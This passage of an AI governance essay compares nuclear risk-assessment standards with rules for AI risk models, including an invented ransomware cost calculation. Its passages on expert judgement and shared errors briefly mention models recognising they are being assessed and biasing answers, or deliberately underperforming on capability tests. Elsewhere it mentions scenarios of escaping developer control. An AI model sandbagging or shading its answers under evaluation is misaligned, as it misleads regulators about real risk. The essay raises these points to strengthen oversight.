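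The public should also see something. Workshop participants favoured sharing the broad lessons of risk models widely and limiting sensitive details to trusted technical bodies. Barrett and colleagues similarly accept that developers can leave details such as security vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them. A rule for AI might divide the material as follows:

| Publish | Submit to the regulator | Keep for audit |
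|---|---|---|
| The decision, the harms covered and those left out | The full risk model and the level claimed for each requirement | Raw results of capability tests and trials |
| The general structure of the risk model | Key assumptions and the results of changing them | Each expert's individual estimates and reasons |
| The reviewers' names, their conflicts of interest and the number of open findings | The complete peer review report and the developer's responses | Earlier versions of the risk model and a log of changes |

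Publishing the number of open findings would put some pressure on developers to resolve them, but it could lead developers to lobby reviewers to record fewer. The regulator's random second reviews would help expose that.

### No settled good practice

The nuclear procedure depends on Category II, which in turn depends on an industry that largely agrees on good practice. AI risk modelling lacks that agreement. If a standards committee defined Level 2 as whatever most frontier developers do, it could make a weak common practice the legal benchmark, and developers would have less reason to improve on it.

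The committee could instead define Level 2 by the evidence behind an estimate. It could require tests on the developer's own system, a range for every estimate, a record of disagreement among the experts and an explanation of how errors in different steps might be linked. Reviewers could then see the basis for each estimate, though the estimates might still be inaccurate.

More detail should not automatically earn a risk model a higher level. Workshop participants doubted that complex risk models are worthwhile when data are poor, because such models can create a false sense of accuracy. The nuclear categories are a bad guide for AI in this respect, because nuclear analysts can often find data to support added detail, while an AI analyst who splits one uncertain step into ten may have to guess the value of each.

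### No record of catastrophes to test against

Banks use risk models to estimate how much they could lose on their trading in a day. Supervisors can compare these estimates with a bank's actual results over a year, or about 250 trading days. If the model estimates the loss that should be exceeded on only 1% of days, the bank's losses should exceed that estimate on two or three days out of 250. Under the rules of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, supervisors presume that a model is faulty if losses exceed the estimate on ten or more days. With a sound model, that would happen less than once in a thousand years.

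Nobody can check a risk model's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe against outcomes. Suppose one model puts the chance at 1% a year and another puts it at 10%. A year without a catastrophe has a 99% chance of happening if the first is right and a 90% chance if the second is right, so the regulator learns almost nothing from one such year. The chance of ten such years in a row is 90% under the first model and 35% under the second, so they would favour the lower estimate but not prove it right. By then, developers would have replaced the AI system many times.

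Even the bank test has limits, because a period of 250 ordinary days may not include a financial crisis. A model can therefore pass without evidence that it handles extreme losses well. The same caution applies to the parts of an AI risk model that a regulator can test.

Regulators can test some parts of a risk model. Criminals attack hospitals fairly often, so a regulator could compare the model's predictions of ordinary attacks with later records. But Jackson and colleagues report that sources differ widely on how much damage attacks cause, and that records often do not show whether AI was involved. Uplift will also get harder to estimate as AI spreads, because there will be fewer attacks without AI to compare with. Researchers may then have to rely on controlled trials like the one described earlier, which can test one step of a risk model but not the whole path to a catastrophe.

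Reviewers can also check whether a risk model is stable. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether its inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. If the chance of an attacker getting in matters most with one panel and the number of attackers matters most with another, a developer should not use the model to decide which safeguard to build first. If the order stays the same, the model is at least coherent, though it may still be wrong.

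A second risk model, built by a different team on different assumptions, would be a stronger check, because the regulator could be more confident in results that both models produced. The two models may also support the same action even if their totals differ. If one estimates yearly harm at $20 million and the other at $80 million, but better monitoring gives the largest reduction in both, the developer can safely start with monitoring.

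Some workshop participants thought developers should produce the basic risk model and outside evaluators should be able to challenge or extend it using their own information. This seems sensible for the most important releases, but it would be too expensive for every decision, and two teams that read the same research may overlook the same things.

### Missing scenarios

Nuclear reviewers can compare a company's probabilistic risk assessment with a list of hazards in the NRC's guide and ask why the company left any of them out. For AI, researchers have not agreed how many scenarios are enough. Jackson and colleagues report that coverage of scenarios is only partial even in cybersecurity, which has good catalogues of attack methods. Coverage is worse for scenarios in which a system escapes its developer's control, because there are no comparable past events.

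The NRC's definition of a significant accident sequence could mislead a reviewer if it were applied to an incomplete AI risk model. Analysts rank the sequences for each type of hazard by their contribution to the risk. The significant ones are those that together make up 95% of the total, plus any that contribute more than 1% on their own. This is a good way to focus a review if the list is nearly complete. But if an AI risk model leaves out the largest scenario, the percentages still add up to 100, and the reviewer will concentrate on smaller ones.

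Peer reviewers could start from the regulator's list of harms and attackers, proposed earlier, and write their own scenarios before reading the developer's. The regulator could also require a systematic search. In one framework that Jackson and colleagues describe, analysts go through a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. They then work forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from the harms to the system.

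The search will still miss some scenarios, so the risk estimate is a lower bound. If the estimate already exceeds the legal limit, the developer cannot defend the system by pointing out that the list of scenarios is incomplete. If it falls below the limit, the regulator needs to add a margin for the missing scenarios. Choosing the size of that margin is both a political and a technical decision.

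### Heavy use of expert judgement

Nuclear analysts also use expert judgement, but they can support many of their estimates with records of equipment failures. AI developers often turn to experts because the developers' tests do not measure what is needed for the risk model. A test may show that a system can find a flaw in a practice network, but not how often criminals would succeed against a real hospital whose staff are defending its network. Jackson and colleagues warn that relying too much on experts moves the uncertainty into the experts' judgement instead of reducing it.

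An average can hide disagreement among experts. If four experts put the chance of success at 20% and four put it at 80%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes. A reviewer should therefore see the individual estimates and the reasons behind them. The regulator could also require experts to answer some questions with known answers, which would reveal those who are consistently overconfident.

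Language models that play the experts are cheaper than people and can answer far more questions, but they belong to the same family of technology as the systems whose risk they are estimating. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models could recognise that they are taking part in an assessment, which could bias their answers. A developer should at least not use the system under review to estimate its own danger. Having human experts check a sample of the answers, as suggested earlier, would also help, although groups of human experts often disagree with each other.

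### Limiting the decision to what the model supports

The NRC's option of limiting a change to the conditions that a PRA covers would be especially useful when a risk model is only partly convincing, because the regulator could restrict the release instead of blocking it or approving it outright. Suppose a developer has a sound risk model for cyberattacks but a poor one for biological weapons. The regulator could allow the release on condition that the developer blocks detailed help with biology for everyone except vetted researchers, and could lift the condition once the risk model for biological weapons passes review.

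This approach only works if the block is reliable, so peer reviewers would have to test it as thoroughly as they test the estimates. It also wouldn't work for a model whose weights the developer wants to publish, because users could remove the block. In that case the regulator should withhold approval until the risk model for biological weapons is good enough.

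## A worked example: one cyber risk model under three legal routes

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI system that is good at finding flaws in software. It submits a risk model of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand money. All the figures in this case are invented. Because the release is public, the regulator expects the risk model to meet Level 2 of the imaginary standard XYZ 100 throughout. Level 2 corresponds to Category II in the nuclear standard. A separate rule forbids releasing any system that would add more than $300 million to expected yearly losses. The laws of the EU, California and New York set no such limit.

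The developer counts 200 criminal groups, each making five attempts a year. Without the AI system, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million:

200 × 5 × 0.02 × $10 million = $200 million a year

With the system, the developer expects each group to make half as many attempts again, or 7.5 a year, and 3% of them to succeed:

200 × 7.5 × 0.03 × $10 million = $450 million a year

The increase is $250 million, which is $50 million below the limit.

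Peer reviewers find that two of the inputs reach only Level 1. The developer copied the number of groups from an industry report, but Level 2 requires a count checked against incident records. It based the 3% success rate on published tests of similar AI systems and the opinions of a few specialists, rather than on the controlled trial of its own system that Level 2 requires.

### Which shortfall could change the decision?

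The industry report gives a range of 180 to 220 groups. The same groups appear in both calculations, so each one adds only $1.25 million to the increase. The increase is $225 million with 180 groups and $275 million with 220. The system would cross the limit only if the developer had missed more than 40 groups.

The success rate is much more delicate. Some of the specialists think 4% is plausible, which would make the increase $400 million. The system reaches the limit when:

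200 × 7.5 × success rate × $10 million − $200 million = $300 million

That gives a success rate of about 3.33%. An error of one success per 300 attempts is therefore enough to change the decision, so the success rate is a key assumption.

The number of groups could still matter in combination with the success rate. With 220 groups, the crossing point falls to 3.15%. If a trial put the success rate at 3.2%, the system would pass with 200 groups and fail with 220, so the regulator would have to recheck the count.

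The developer should also test the inputs that did reach Level 2, because an input with good evidence can still be a key assumption. The AI system leads to 25 extra successful attacks a year, so the increase would pass $300 million if each attack cost more than $12 million instead of $10 million.

### Under incorporation

If a regulation incorporates XYZ 100 and requires Level 2 before release, both shortfalls are violations, and the sensitivity test on the number of groups is no defence. The developer has to fix both inputs before it can lawfully release the system.

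The developer could ask for an exemption if the regulation offers one on the same grounds as the US rules on pressure vessels. For the number of groups, it would argue that checking incident records would take months without a compensating gain in safety. The regulator should probably agree. The developer could not make this argument for the success rate, because a better estimate might stop the release.

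Treating both shortfalls as violations can skew the developer's priorities. If checking the count takes two weeks and running the trial takes four months, the developer can halve its number of violations in two weeks without making the decision any safer.

Enforcement is easier, though, because the regulator only has to show that the developer never ran the trial, not that 3% is too low.

### Under endorsement

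Now suppose the regulator has endorsed XYZ 100 in a guide, and the statute lets it hold back a release until the risk model is good enough for the decision. The developer reports both shortfalls. It submits the range for the number of groups, the results at each end of that range, and the point where the system would cross the limit. The regulator can accept the Level 1 evidence if it believes the range.

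The range covers only groups that were already active, not newcomers like the 20 in the hospital example. Newcomers appear only in the second calculation, so each adds $2.25 million to the increase, and 23 would push it over the limit. The developer's sensitivity test is convincing only if the developer can also show that few newcomers are likely.

For the success rate, the developer needs better evidence or a restriction on the release. Suppose it runs simulated attacks on test networks and 3% succeed. A simple calculation that treats the attacks as independent shows that the developer would need about 7,000 attacks to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3.33%. If only 2.5% succeeded, about 950 would be enough. A trial of realistic size can therefore justify the release only if the result is comfortably below the crossing point.

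A restriction may be quicker. The increase is proportional to the share of criminal groups that can use the system. At a success rate of 4%, the developer would have to keep out a quarter of the groups to cut the increase from $400 million to $300 million. With 220 groups and the same success rate, it would have to keep out about a third.

The developer might do this by releasing the system only to vetted customers, if it can show that the vetting works.

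### Under the EU presumption

Suppose the EU had adopted the same $300 million limit and the Commission had cited a European version of XYZ 100. Neither shortfall would then be a violation, but the developer would lose the presumption of conformity on the points the two requirements cover. It would have to show by other means that it had met its duty on those points.

If the standard's annex links all the cyber clauses to the law as one block, the developer could lose the presumption for its whole cyber assessment because of these two weak inputs.

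It needs much the same evidence as under endorsement. Its sensitivity test is a good argument that a rough count of groups was adequate. It has no such argument for the success rate, so it would need a trial, a restriction or some other convincing evidence.

The main difference is timing. EU law does not require approval before release, so the developer could release the system based on its 3% estimate and defend it only if the Commission asked. If the true rate were 4%, companies could lose an extra $400 million in the year it might take the Commission to find out.

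| Route | Number of groups (180 to 220) | Success rate (3%, possibly 4%) | Can the developer release the system now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Violation, unless the regulator grants an exemption | Violation | No |
| Endorsement | Acceptable if the sensitivity test is sound | Needs better evidence or a restriction | Only with a restriction that works |
| EU presumption | No presumption, but the sensitivity test helps to show compliance | No presumption, and the developer needs other evidence | Yes, at the risk of later action by the Commission |

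Fixing both shortfalls would not guarantee a release under any of the routes. If a large trial put the success rate at 3.5%, the risk model would meet Level 2 on that input, but the increase would be $325 million, so the system would fail the separate limit.

### How the inputs compare with published models

The invented case has the same basic structure as real cyber risk models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* builds one in six steps:

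1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into inputs that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its score on a test.
5. Ask experts how each input would change as the score rises.
6. Combine the estimates, including their uncertainty, by running the calculation many times with different values.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. In the scenario closest to the invented case, teams of about ten criminals carry out ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees, breaking in through a flaw in a public-facing web application.

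| Input, without AI | Invented case | Murray and colleagues: most likely value (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 10 (1 to 40) |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 200 (75 to 500) |
| Success rate | 2% | 6.4% |
| Cost of each success | $10 million | About $0.8 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $200 million | $102 million |

The totals differ by only a factor of two, although the number of attempts per group differs by a factor of 40. This coincidence is a useful warning to a regulator that very different inputs can produce a plausible total.

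#### The number of groups

The published range for the number of groups is far wider than the invented one. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal affiliates, which rent ransomware from its developers, and assumed that 200 of these were ten-person teams. They also assumed that 40% of the teams attacked companies of the relevant size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the remainder got in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine teams, which they rounded to ten. Every share is uncertain, and halving any one halves the estimate.

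If the developer's count had a similar spread, from a tenth of the central figure to four times it, it would range from 20 to 800 groups, and the increase would range from $25 million to $1 billion. The number of groups would then become a key assumption, and the sensitivity test would no longer justify Level 1 evidence. The lenient treatment under endorsement therefore depends heavily on the range of 180 to 220 groups, which looks too narrow for a criminal market that nobody can observe directly.

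#### The cost of an attack

The $10 million cost is plausible for large companies. CSIS's *Who Pays?* lists ransom payments of $4.4 million by Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million by the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million by the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026. Disruption, legal fees and recovery add to the cost. But these are prominent cases, so they are a poor guide to the average cost.

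Murray and colleagues estimated that an attack on one of their smaller companies costs an average of $165,000 in ransom, counting victims who pay nothing, and $650,000 in recovery. At $815,000 per attack, the 25 extra attacks in the invented case would add only about $20 million a year. A reviewer should check that the cost estimate and the success rate are based on the same kind of company.

#### The effect of AI

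To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues used the tests Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. They asked experts to estimate each input if criminals had full access to an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Nine human experts did this for the ransomware scenario above, in two rounds with a discussion between them. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing five different experts.

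In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected harm. The estimated harm was even greater for a system able to solve every task in the tests. In some scenarios, the increase came mainly from more attacks, and in others it came mainly from attacks being more likely to succeed or more damaging.

The human and simulated experts disagreed enough to matter to a regulator. In the scenario that both groups assessed, their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the total increase were sometimes more than ten times as high. If the 1,500 yearly attempts in the invented case had come from simulated experts, and a human panel would have estimated 5,000, using the panel's figure would change the increase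 from $250 million to $1.3 billion.

The results are also very uncertain. For the ransomware scenario with the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates gave a most likely yearly loss of $103 million, with a 5th percentile of $9 million and a 95th percentile of $1.7 billion. With a range that wide, a margin of $50 million means little. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and suggest using the results to compare risks and set priorities.

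A rule with a numerical limit would have to specify which number counts. The most likely value can be far below the average when a few outcomes are very bad. The formula that the researchers used for quantities shows why:

average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose an expert thinks the most likely number of groups is ten, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 40. The average is 13.5. If the expert narrows the range to 5–15, the average falls to 10, although the most likely number has not changed.

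This seems to have affected the published results, in which AI appeared to reduce the risk in two of the nine scenarios. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to those experts giving narrower ranges than those in the original estimates without AI. A reviewer should therefore check whether a fall in risk comes from new evidence or only from a narrower range.

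Reviewers can catch errors of other kinds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a small experiment in which the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a risk model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. One reviewer is too few to prove much, but a regulator could test its own peer reviewers by planting errors in the same way.

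### What the example leaves out

The sensitivity tests above mostly change one input at a time, but the inputs probably move together. If AI makes attacks more successful, more criminals will want to try them. If the success rate is 3.2% instead of 3%, or attempts rise by 60% instead of 50%, either change alone makes the increase $280 million. If both happen, it is $312 million, which is over the limit. The method's designers acknowledge that they did not model this link between success and the number of attackers.

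A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong forum post, makes a stronger version of the point. Attacks might increase rapidly once they become very profitable, so multiplying a few averages could be less informative than asking experts directly how much damage they expect. That is a fair criticism of the arithmetic, but a single estimate of total damage would give a regulator no separate inputs to check, and the commenter accepts that explicit models have large benefits for auditing. A regulator could ask for both the model and the direct estimate, and require the developer to explain any large difference.

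The tests of the AI system are another source of error that can affect more than one input. If the developer failed to bring out the system's full ability, or the system deliberately performed badly, the estimates of both attempts and success would be too low. Changing one input at a time would not reveal this shared error.

Other omissions could make the estimate too high. The example assumes that companies do not improve their defences, although they could use AI to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. Murray and colleagues also left this out because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

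The example covers only one kind of attack. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models a different one, in which AI helps attackers build programs like WannaCry and NotPetya that spread by themselves and damage data. According to the paper, the main obstacle is finding flaws that let a worm take over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. The system in the invented case is good at a similar task. If it raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm from 1% to 2%, it would add $100 million to the expected loss. That would bring the total increase to $350 million, and the system would fail even if every estimate about ransomware were right.

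A limit on expected losses also treats very different dangers alike. Forty-five ransomware attacks a year at $10 million each have the same expected cost as a 1% yearly chance of a $45 billion disaster, but a government might tolerate the attacks but not the risk of the disaster. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a certain amount. A regulator could set a second limit in that form, for example by forbidding any system that raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss by more than 0.1 percentage points. The regulator could not use the invented risk model to check whether the system met that limit, because the model contains only average losses.

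## Keeping the standard current as AI changes

A developer's risk model, the standard it follows and the law that cites the standard can each go out of date. Suppose a risk model assumes that criminals need a skilled programmer to use an AI system. If a new version of the system makes that assumption false, the developer can correct its risk model in weeks. If XYZ 100 requires the assumption, the committee has to revise the standard. If a regulation incorporates the old edition, developers may have to keep making the assumption even after the committee has dropped it.

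### How long each route has taken

| Route | Document | Starting point | Legal effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | 2021 boiler code | Published in 2021 | Incorporated in August 2024 | About 3 years |
| Incorporation | 2023 boiler code | Published in 2023 | Proposed in February 2026, but not in the regulation by July | About 3 years, unfinished |
| Endorsement | 2009 PRA standard | Published in February 2009 | Endorsed in March 2009 | 1 month |
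| Endorsement | 2024 PRA standard | Published in March 2024 | No endorsement by August 2025 | At least 17 months |
| Trial endorsement | PRA standard for advanced reactors | Published in February 2021 | Endorsed for trial use in March 2022 and still on trial in August 2026 | 13 months to the trial |
| FDA recognition | ISO 10993-1 | Published in November 2025 | Mostly recognised in May 2026 | 6 months |
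| EU presumption | Quality management standard for high-risk AI | Requested in May 2023 | Cited in October 2026 | 41 months |

AI developers move much faster. Anthropic, for example, announced Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November. At one major release every six months, a developer would release six systems in the time the NRC took to adopt one edition of the boiler code.

ASME has scheduled a new edition of its boiler code every two years since 2013, so the 2025 edition was due before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed adopting the 2023 one. Delay also costs the industry money. The NRC estimated that adopting the 2023 edition and the latest code cases would save companies and the agency between $9.5 million and $11.7 million overall.

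A regulator can endorse a standard quickly. The NRC endorsed the 2009 PRA standard a month after it was published, so staff had presumably begun their review while the committee was still drafting. The NRC has not matched that speed since. The committee revised the standard in 2013, but the NRC still endorsed the 2009 edition when it updated its guide in 2020.

The old endorsement is still usable partly because the standard's purpose has changed little. According to ASME/ANS, the 2022 edition added many supporting requirements but kept the same overall intent, and the 2024 edition made mostly editorial changes. The 2022 edition did, however, remove Capability Category III, the most rigorous level. The committee reasoned that Category II already required a refined and realistic analysis of the parts that matter most to risk, and that a standard should set only minimum requirements.

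A regulation that required Category III without naming an edition would therefore have lost its meaning in 2022. An AI regulator should name both the level and the edition in its rules and, whenever it adopts a new edition, check every rule that mentions a level.

### When a late standard delays the law

Most of the EU's delay came before publication. CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to deliver standards for high-risk AI. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first one, which covers quality management (how a company organises and documents its work on AI systems). The Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to the technology regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, about 17 months after the original deadline. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated a week later, listed the other standards as still under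 development.

The European Union had already postponed the duties that these standards were meant to support. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, moved the main duties for uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council explained that late standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities, would have made compliance much more expensive.

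Postponing a law is understandable when thousands of companies do not know how to comply with it. But it also lets a committee delay the law by missing its deadline, and some of the companies represented on the committee may benefit from the delay.

The duties for general-purpose models started on time in August 2025, although the Commission had not requested a standard for them. Developers could use the code of practice instead. A law on risk models should likewise set a fixed starting date and require the regulator to publish interim criteria if the standard is late.

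### Endorsing a standard on trial

A regulator can let companies use a new standard before it has settled all of its positions. The NRC did this with a PRA standard for advanced reactors, such as those cooled by gas or molten salt instead of ordinary water. It endorsed the standard with exceptions in *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2022), a trial guide also known as Regulatory Guide 1.247. A trial guide is meant to let the NRC gain experience with the guidance and then revise it.

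After a comment period, a two-year trial began in May 2022, but it did not produce a final guide. According to the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), the agency reissued the guide in August 2026 with minimal changes. Another comment period was to end on 19 October, followed by a three-year trial. If that trial runs its full length, companies will have had only provisional guidance for more than seven years. The NRC will then have to publish a draft of the final guide and take comments on that too.

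Part of the problem seems to be that few companies apply to build advanced reactors, and the NRC wants to resolve the remaining technical issues by testing the guide on actual applications. An AI regulator would get experience faster. If five frontier laboratories each released two major systems a year, a one-year trial would cover ten risk models.

The drawback is that developers cannot fully rely on a trial endorsement. A developer might spend four months on a study that the regulator later decides is inadequate. The regulator could reduce this risk by promising to honour approvals given during the trial unless it finds a serious safety problem.

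A statute should also specify whether a trial endorsement counts as an endorsement. Under a rule like 10 CFR 50.71(h), companies must cover whatever the endorsed standards cover. Without a clear answer, a company might not know whether a provisional text created a binding duty.

### Reviewing new methods separately

No committee can predict every method that analysts will invent, so the 2022 edition of the nuclear standard includes a section on newly developed methods. A method counts as new if it was developed separately from established practice or by fundamentally changing an established method. Peer reviewers assess the method, and a company that adopts it also needs a review of how it has applied the method to its own plant.

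This allows some parts of the system to change faster than the rest. In July 2020, a group of reactor owners issued requirements for reviewing new methods, and the NRC endorsed them that December. The standards committee adopted the group's definitions of PRA maintenance and upgrades in the next edition of its standard, two years later.

For AI, reviewers could approve the use of language models in place of human experts after the comparison on past cyberattacks suggested earlier.

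That approval should name the language model and its version. Otherwise, a developer could pass the review with one model and switch a few months later to another that might give worse estimates. Repeating the comparison for each version would take far less work than reviewing the whole method again.

Separate reviews can also miss the shared errors described earlier, for example when two approved methods rely on the same flawed capability test, so the reviewers of the full risk model still have to check for such errors.

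### Writing requirements as objectives

A standard lasts longer if it specifies what an analysis must achieve but leaves the method open. In 2022, the nuclear committee moved references to outside documents from individual requirements into notes, as examples of one way to comply. The committee can now add a better example without changing the requirement.

Capability tests are where an AI standard would probably go out of date first. XYZ 100 might contain this requirement:

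> The developer shall report the system's score on the 40 hacking tasks in Annex B.

Once AI systems can solve all 40 tasks, the score no longer shows how capable they are. A developer could report 40 out of 40 for two systems even if one was far more dangerous. An objective would last longer:

> The developer shall test the system on tasks hard enough that it fails at least a tenth of them, and shall explain how the tasks relate to each step of the scenario.

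A developer could game this by adding a few impossible tasks to reach a tenth, so reviewers would have to judge whether the failures revealed anything about the system's limits.

Bisconti and Galisai suggest a middle approach, in which an AI standard would require developers to test against a library of simulated threats and refresh it periodically. For risk models, the regulator or an independent laboratory should maintain the library, because a developer that chose its own threats could leave out the ones its system handled badly.

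### Giving endorsements an expiry date

An expiry date forces the regulator to review a standard. If an endorsement lasts two years, officials cannot leave the standard in force for 17 years because nobody has found time to revise it.

However, the regulator may also be late with the renewal. According to the 2026 notice, the first trial of Regulatory Guide 1.247 ended in May 2024, 27 months before the NRC reissued the guide. Yet the NRC's *Endorsement of ASME/ANS RA-S-1.4 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Standard* records that staff had decided in early 2024 to extend the trial. A company that read both could reasonably wonder what the guide's status was during those 27 months.

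The law should therefore specify what happens if the regulator misses the date. If the endorsement lapses, developers that followed the standard suddenly have to justify all their methods themselves. If it continues automatically, the expiry date has no effect. As a compromise, the law could extend the endorsement once for six months and require the regulator to publish its reasons. After that, developers could still use the standard, but they would have to explain why each important method remained suitable.

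### Updating when something changes

The experts at the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues did not agree on how often developers should update their risk models. They generally wanted new evidence to trigger updates, as mentioned earlier, and plausible triggers include:

- the release of a much more capable AI system;
- evidence of a new kind of attack;
- results from a new capability evaluation;
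- the failure of a core assumption.

Developers could watch for these events by tracking each assumption, the evidence for it and the analysts' confidence in it. Useful sources include incident databases, reports from security companies and records of how customers use the system.

It is hard to decide when a change is large enough to require an update. A developer that wants to avoid one can argue that its new system is only slightly better than the last. It could also split a large improvement into ten small releases, none of which triggers an update. The standard should therefore measure change since the last full review rather than since the last release.

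The trigger for a key assumption can be a number. In the earlier ransomware example, the decision changed when the success rate of attacks passed about 3.33%. The developer could record that figure in its risk model and promise to reopen the decision if new evidence put the rate above it. Bisconti and Galisai similarly recommend that providers write down in advance which changes will require a new evaluation.

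Not every change justifies a full review. If every change required one, a developer that adjusts its system weekly would need 52 reviews a year. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards separate what a company can monitor continuously, what it should test periodically and what requires a formal reassessment. For example, a developer might monitor for misuse continuously, repeat its capability tests every quarter and redo the risk model when it gives the system a new tool.

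#### The moving baseline

Updates can also make a risk look smaller than it is. In the hospital example, yearly harm was $20 million without the AI system, and the developer's threshold for uplift was $15 million. If the developer releases a system that raises yearly harm to $30 million, the uplift is $10 million, so the release passes.

For the next system, the developer updates its baseline to $30 million, because criminals already have the first system. If the new system raises the harm to $40 million, the uplift is again $10 million. After four such releases, yearly harm has risen from $20 million to $60 million, although the uplift from each release was below the threshold.

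The updated baseline correctly measures what each new system adds, but the standard should also require a fixed baseline, such as the harm expected without any frontier AI, so that the regulator can see the total increase. A fixed baseline will become harder to estimate as AI spreads, so the developer should keep the original evidence for it.

### The cost of changing too often

Developers need to know what the regulator will accept before they begin an expensive study. Suppose an uplift study takes four months and peer review takes two. If the standard changes every six months, a developer that starts even a month after a new edition appears will finish under rules that did not exist when it designed the study.

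Reviewers have a similar problem. They learn what a good answer looks like by seeing many risk models built to the same requirements. If a new edition came out every six months and reviewers saw ten risk models a year, they would see only about five before the requirements changed.

Frequent changes also make results harder to compare. If a developer's estimate falls from $45 million to $30 million after a new edition, the system may have become safer or the new method may produce lower numbers. To find out which, the regulator could ask the developer to calculate at least the most important estimates under both editions.

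Two rules would help. A developer could finish a study under the edition in force when the study began, if it finished within, say, six months. The committee could publish major editions every two years and issue only urgent corrections in between. A regulator should be able to override both rules if the standard has a serious fault, such as leaving out theft by insiders.

### What the nuclear backfitting rule does

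In US nuclear law, 10 CFR 50.109 protects companies from some backfitting. Backfitting means changing a plant, its design, or the procedures or organisation needed to run it because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has adopted a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. If the definition left out interpretations, the NRC could avoid 10 CFR 50.109 by changing its guidance.

The test mentioned earlier requires a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. To meet it, the NRC has to consider, among other things, how much the change would reduce accident risk, what it would cost to install the change and shut the plant down, and whether the plant would become more complicated to run.

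The NRC does not have to pass this test when a change is needed to:

- bring a plant into compliance with existing rules or the company's own written commitments;
- ensure adequate protection of the public;
- define or redefine what level of protection is adequate.

The rule mainly protects existing approvals. A company that asks for something new can generally expect NRC staff to apply their current guidance.

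An AI regulator would need this kind of rule less often because developers release new systems frequently, and most new requirements could apply from the next release. It would need the rule mainly for systems already in use, where it might want a developer to redo its risk model or add safeguards.

Copying the nuclear test for both would be a mistake. To show that a better risk model would substantially improve safety, the regulator would need a reliable estimate of the risk, which it lacks if the existing model is poor. In the hospital example, the developer's calculation left out $15 million of yearly harm, so a regulator relying on that calculation would underestimate the benefit of correcting it.

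NRC rules already treat requests for information more leniently. Under 10 CFR 50.54(f), the agency generally has to show that the potential safety significance of the issue justifies the burden of the request. That test is better suited to an order to redo part of a risk model, because the regulator has to show only that the missing analysis could matter.

The EU's rule for existing high-risk systems protects companies more automatically. Systems already on the market when the new duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. The legislators explained that one unit sold before then is enough to protect later units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

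That approach is simple, but it could discourage improvements. If a major safety fix counts as a significant design change, the company has to meet all the new requirements because it made the system safer. A rule for AI risk models could avoid this by exempting safety fixes and letting the regulator reopen old cases for a good reason:

A new requirement applies to every risk model a developer begins after it takes effect. The regulator may order a developer to update an earlier risk model if the possible effect on safety justifies the work. It may order changes to a released system if they would substantially reduce risk at a reasonable cost, and it need not consider cost if the system exceeds the legal limit on risk. A change that only makes a system safer does not by itself trigger new requirements.

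Developers would no doubt try to describe ordinary upgrades as safety fixes. The word "only" should exclude an update that also adds new abilities, but the regulator would need test results from before and after the change to check for them.
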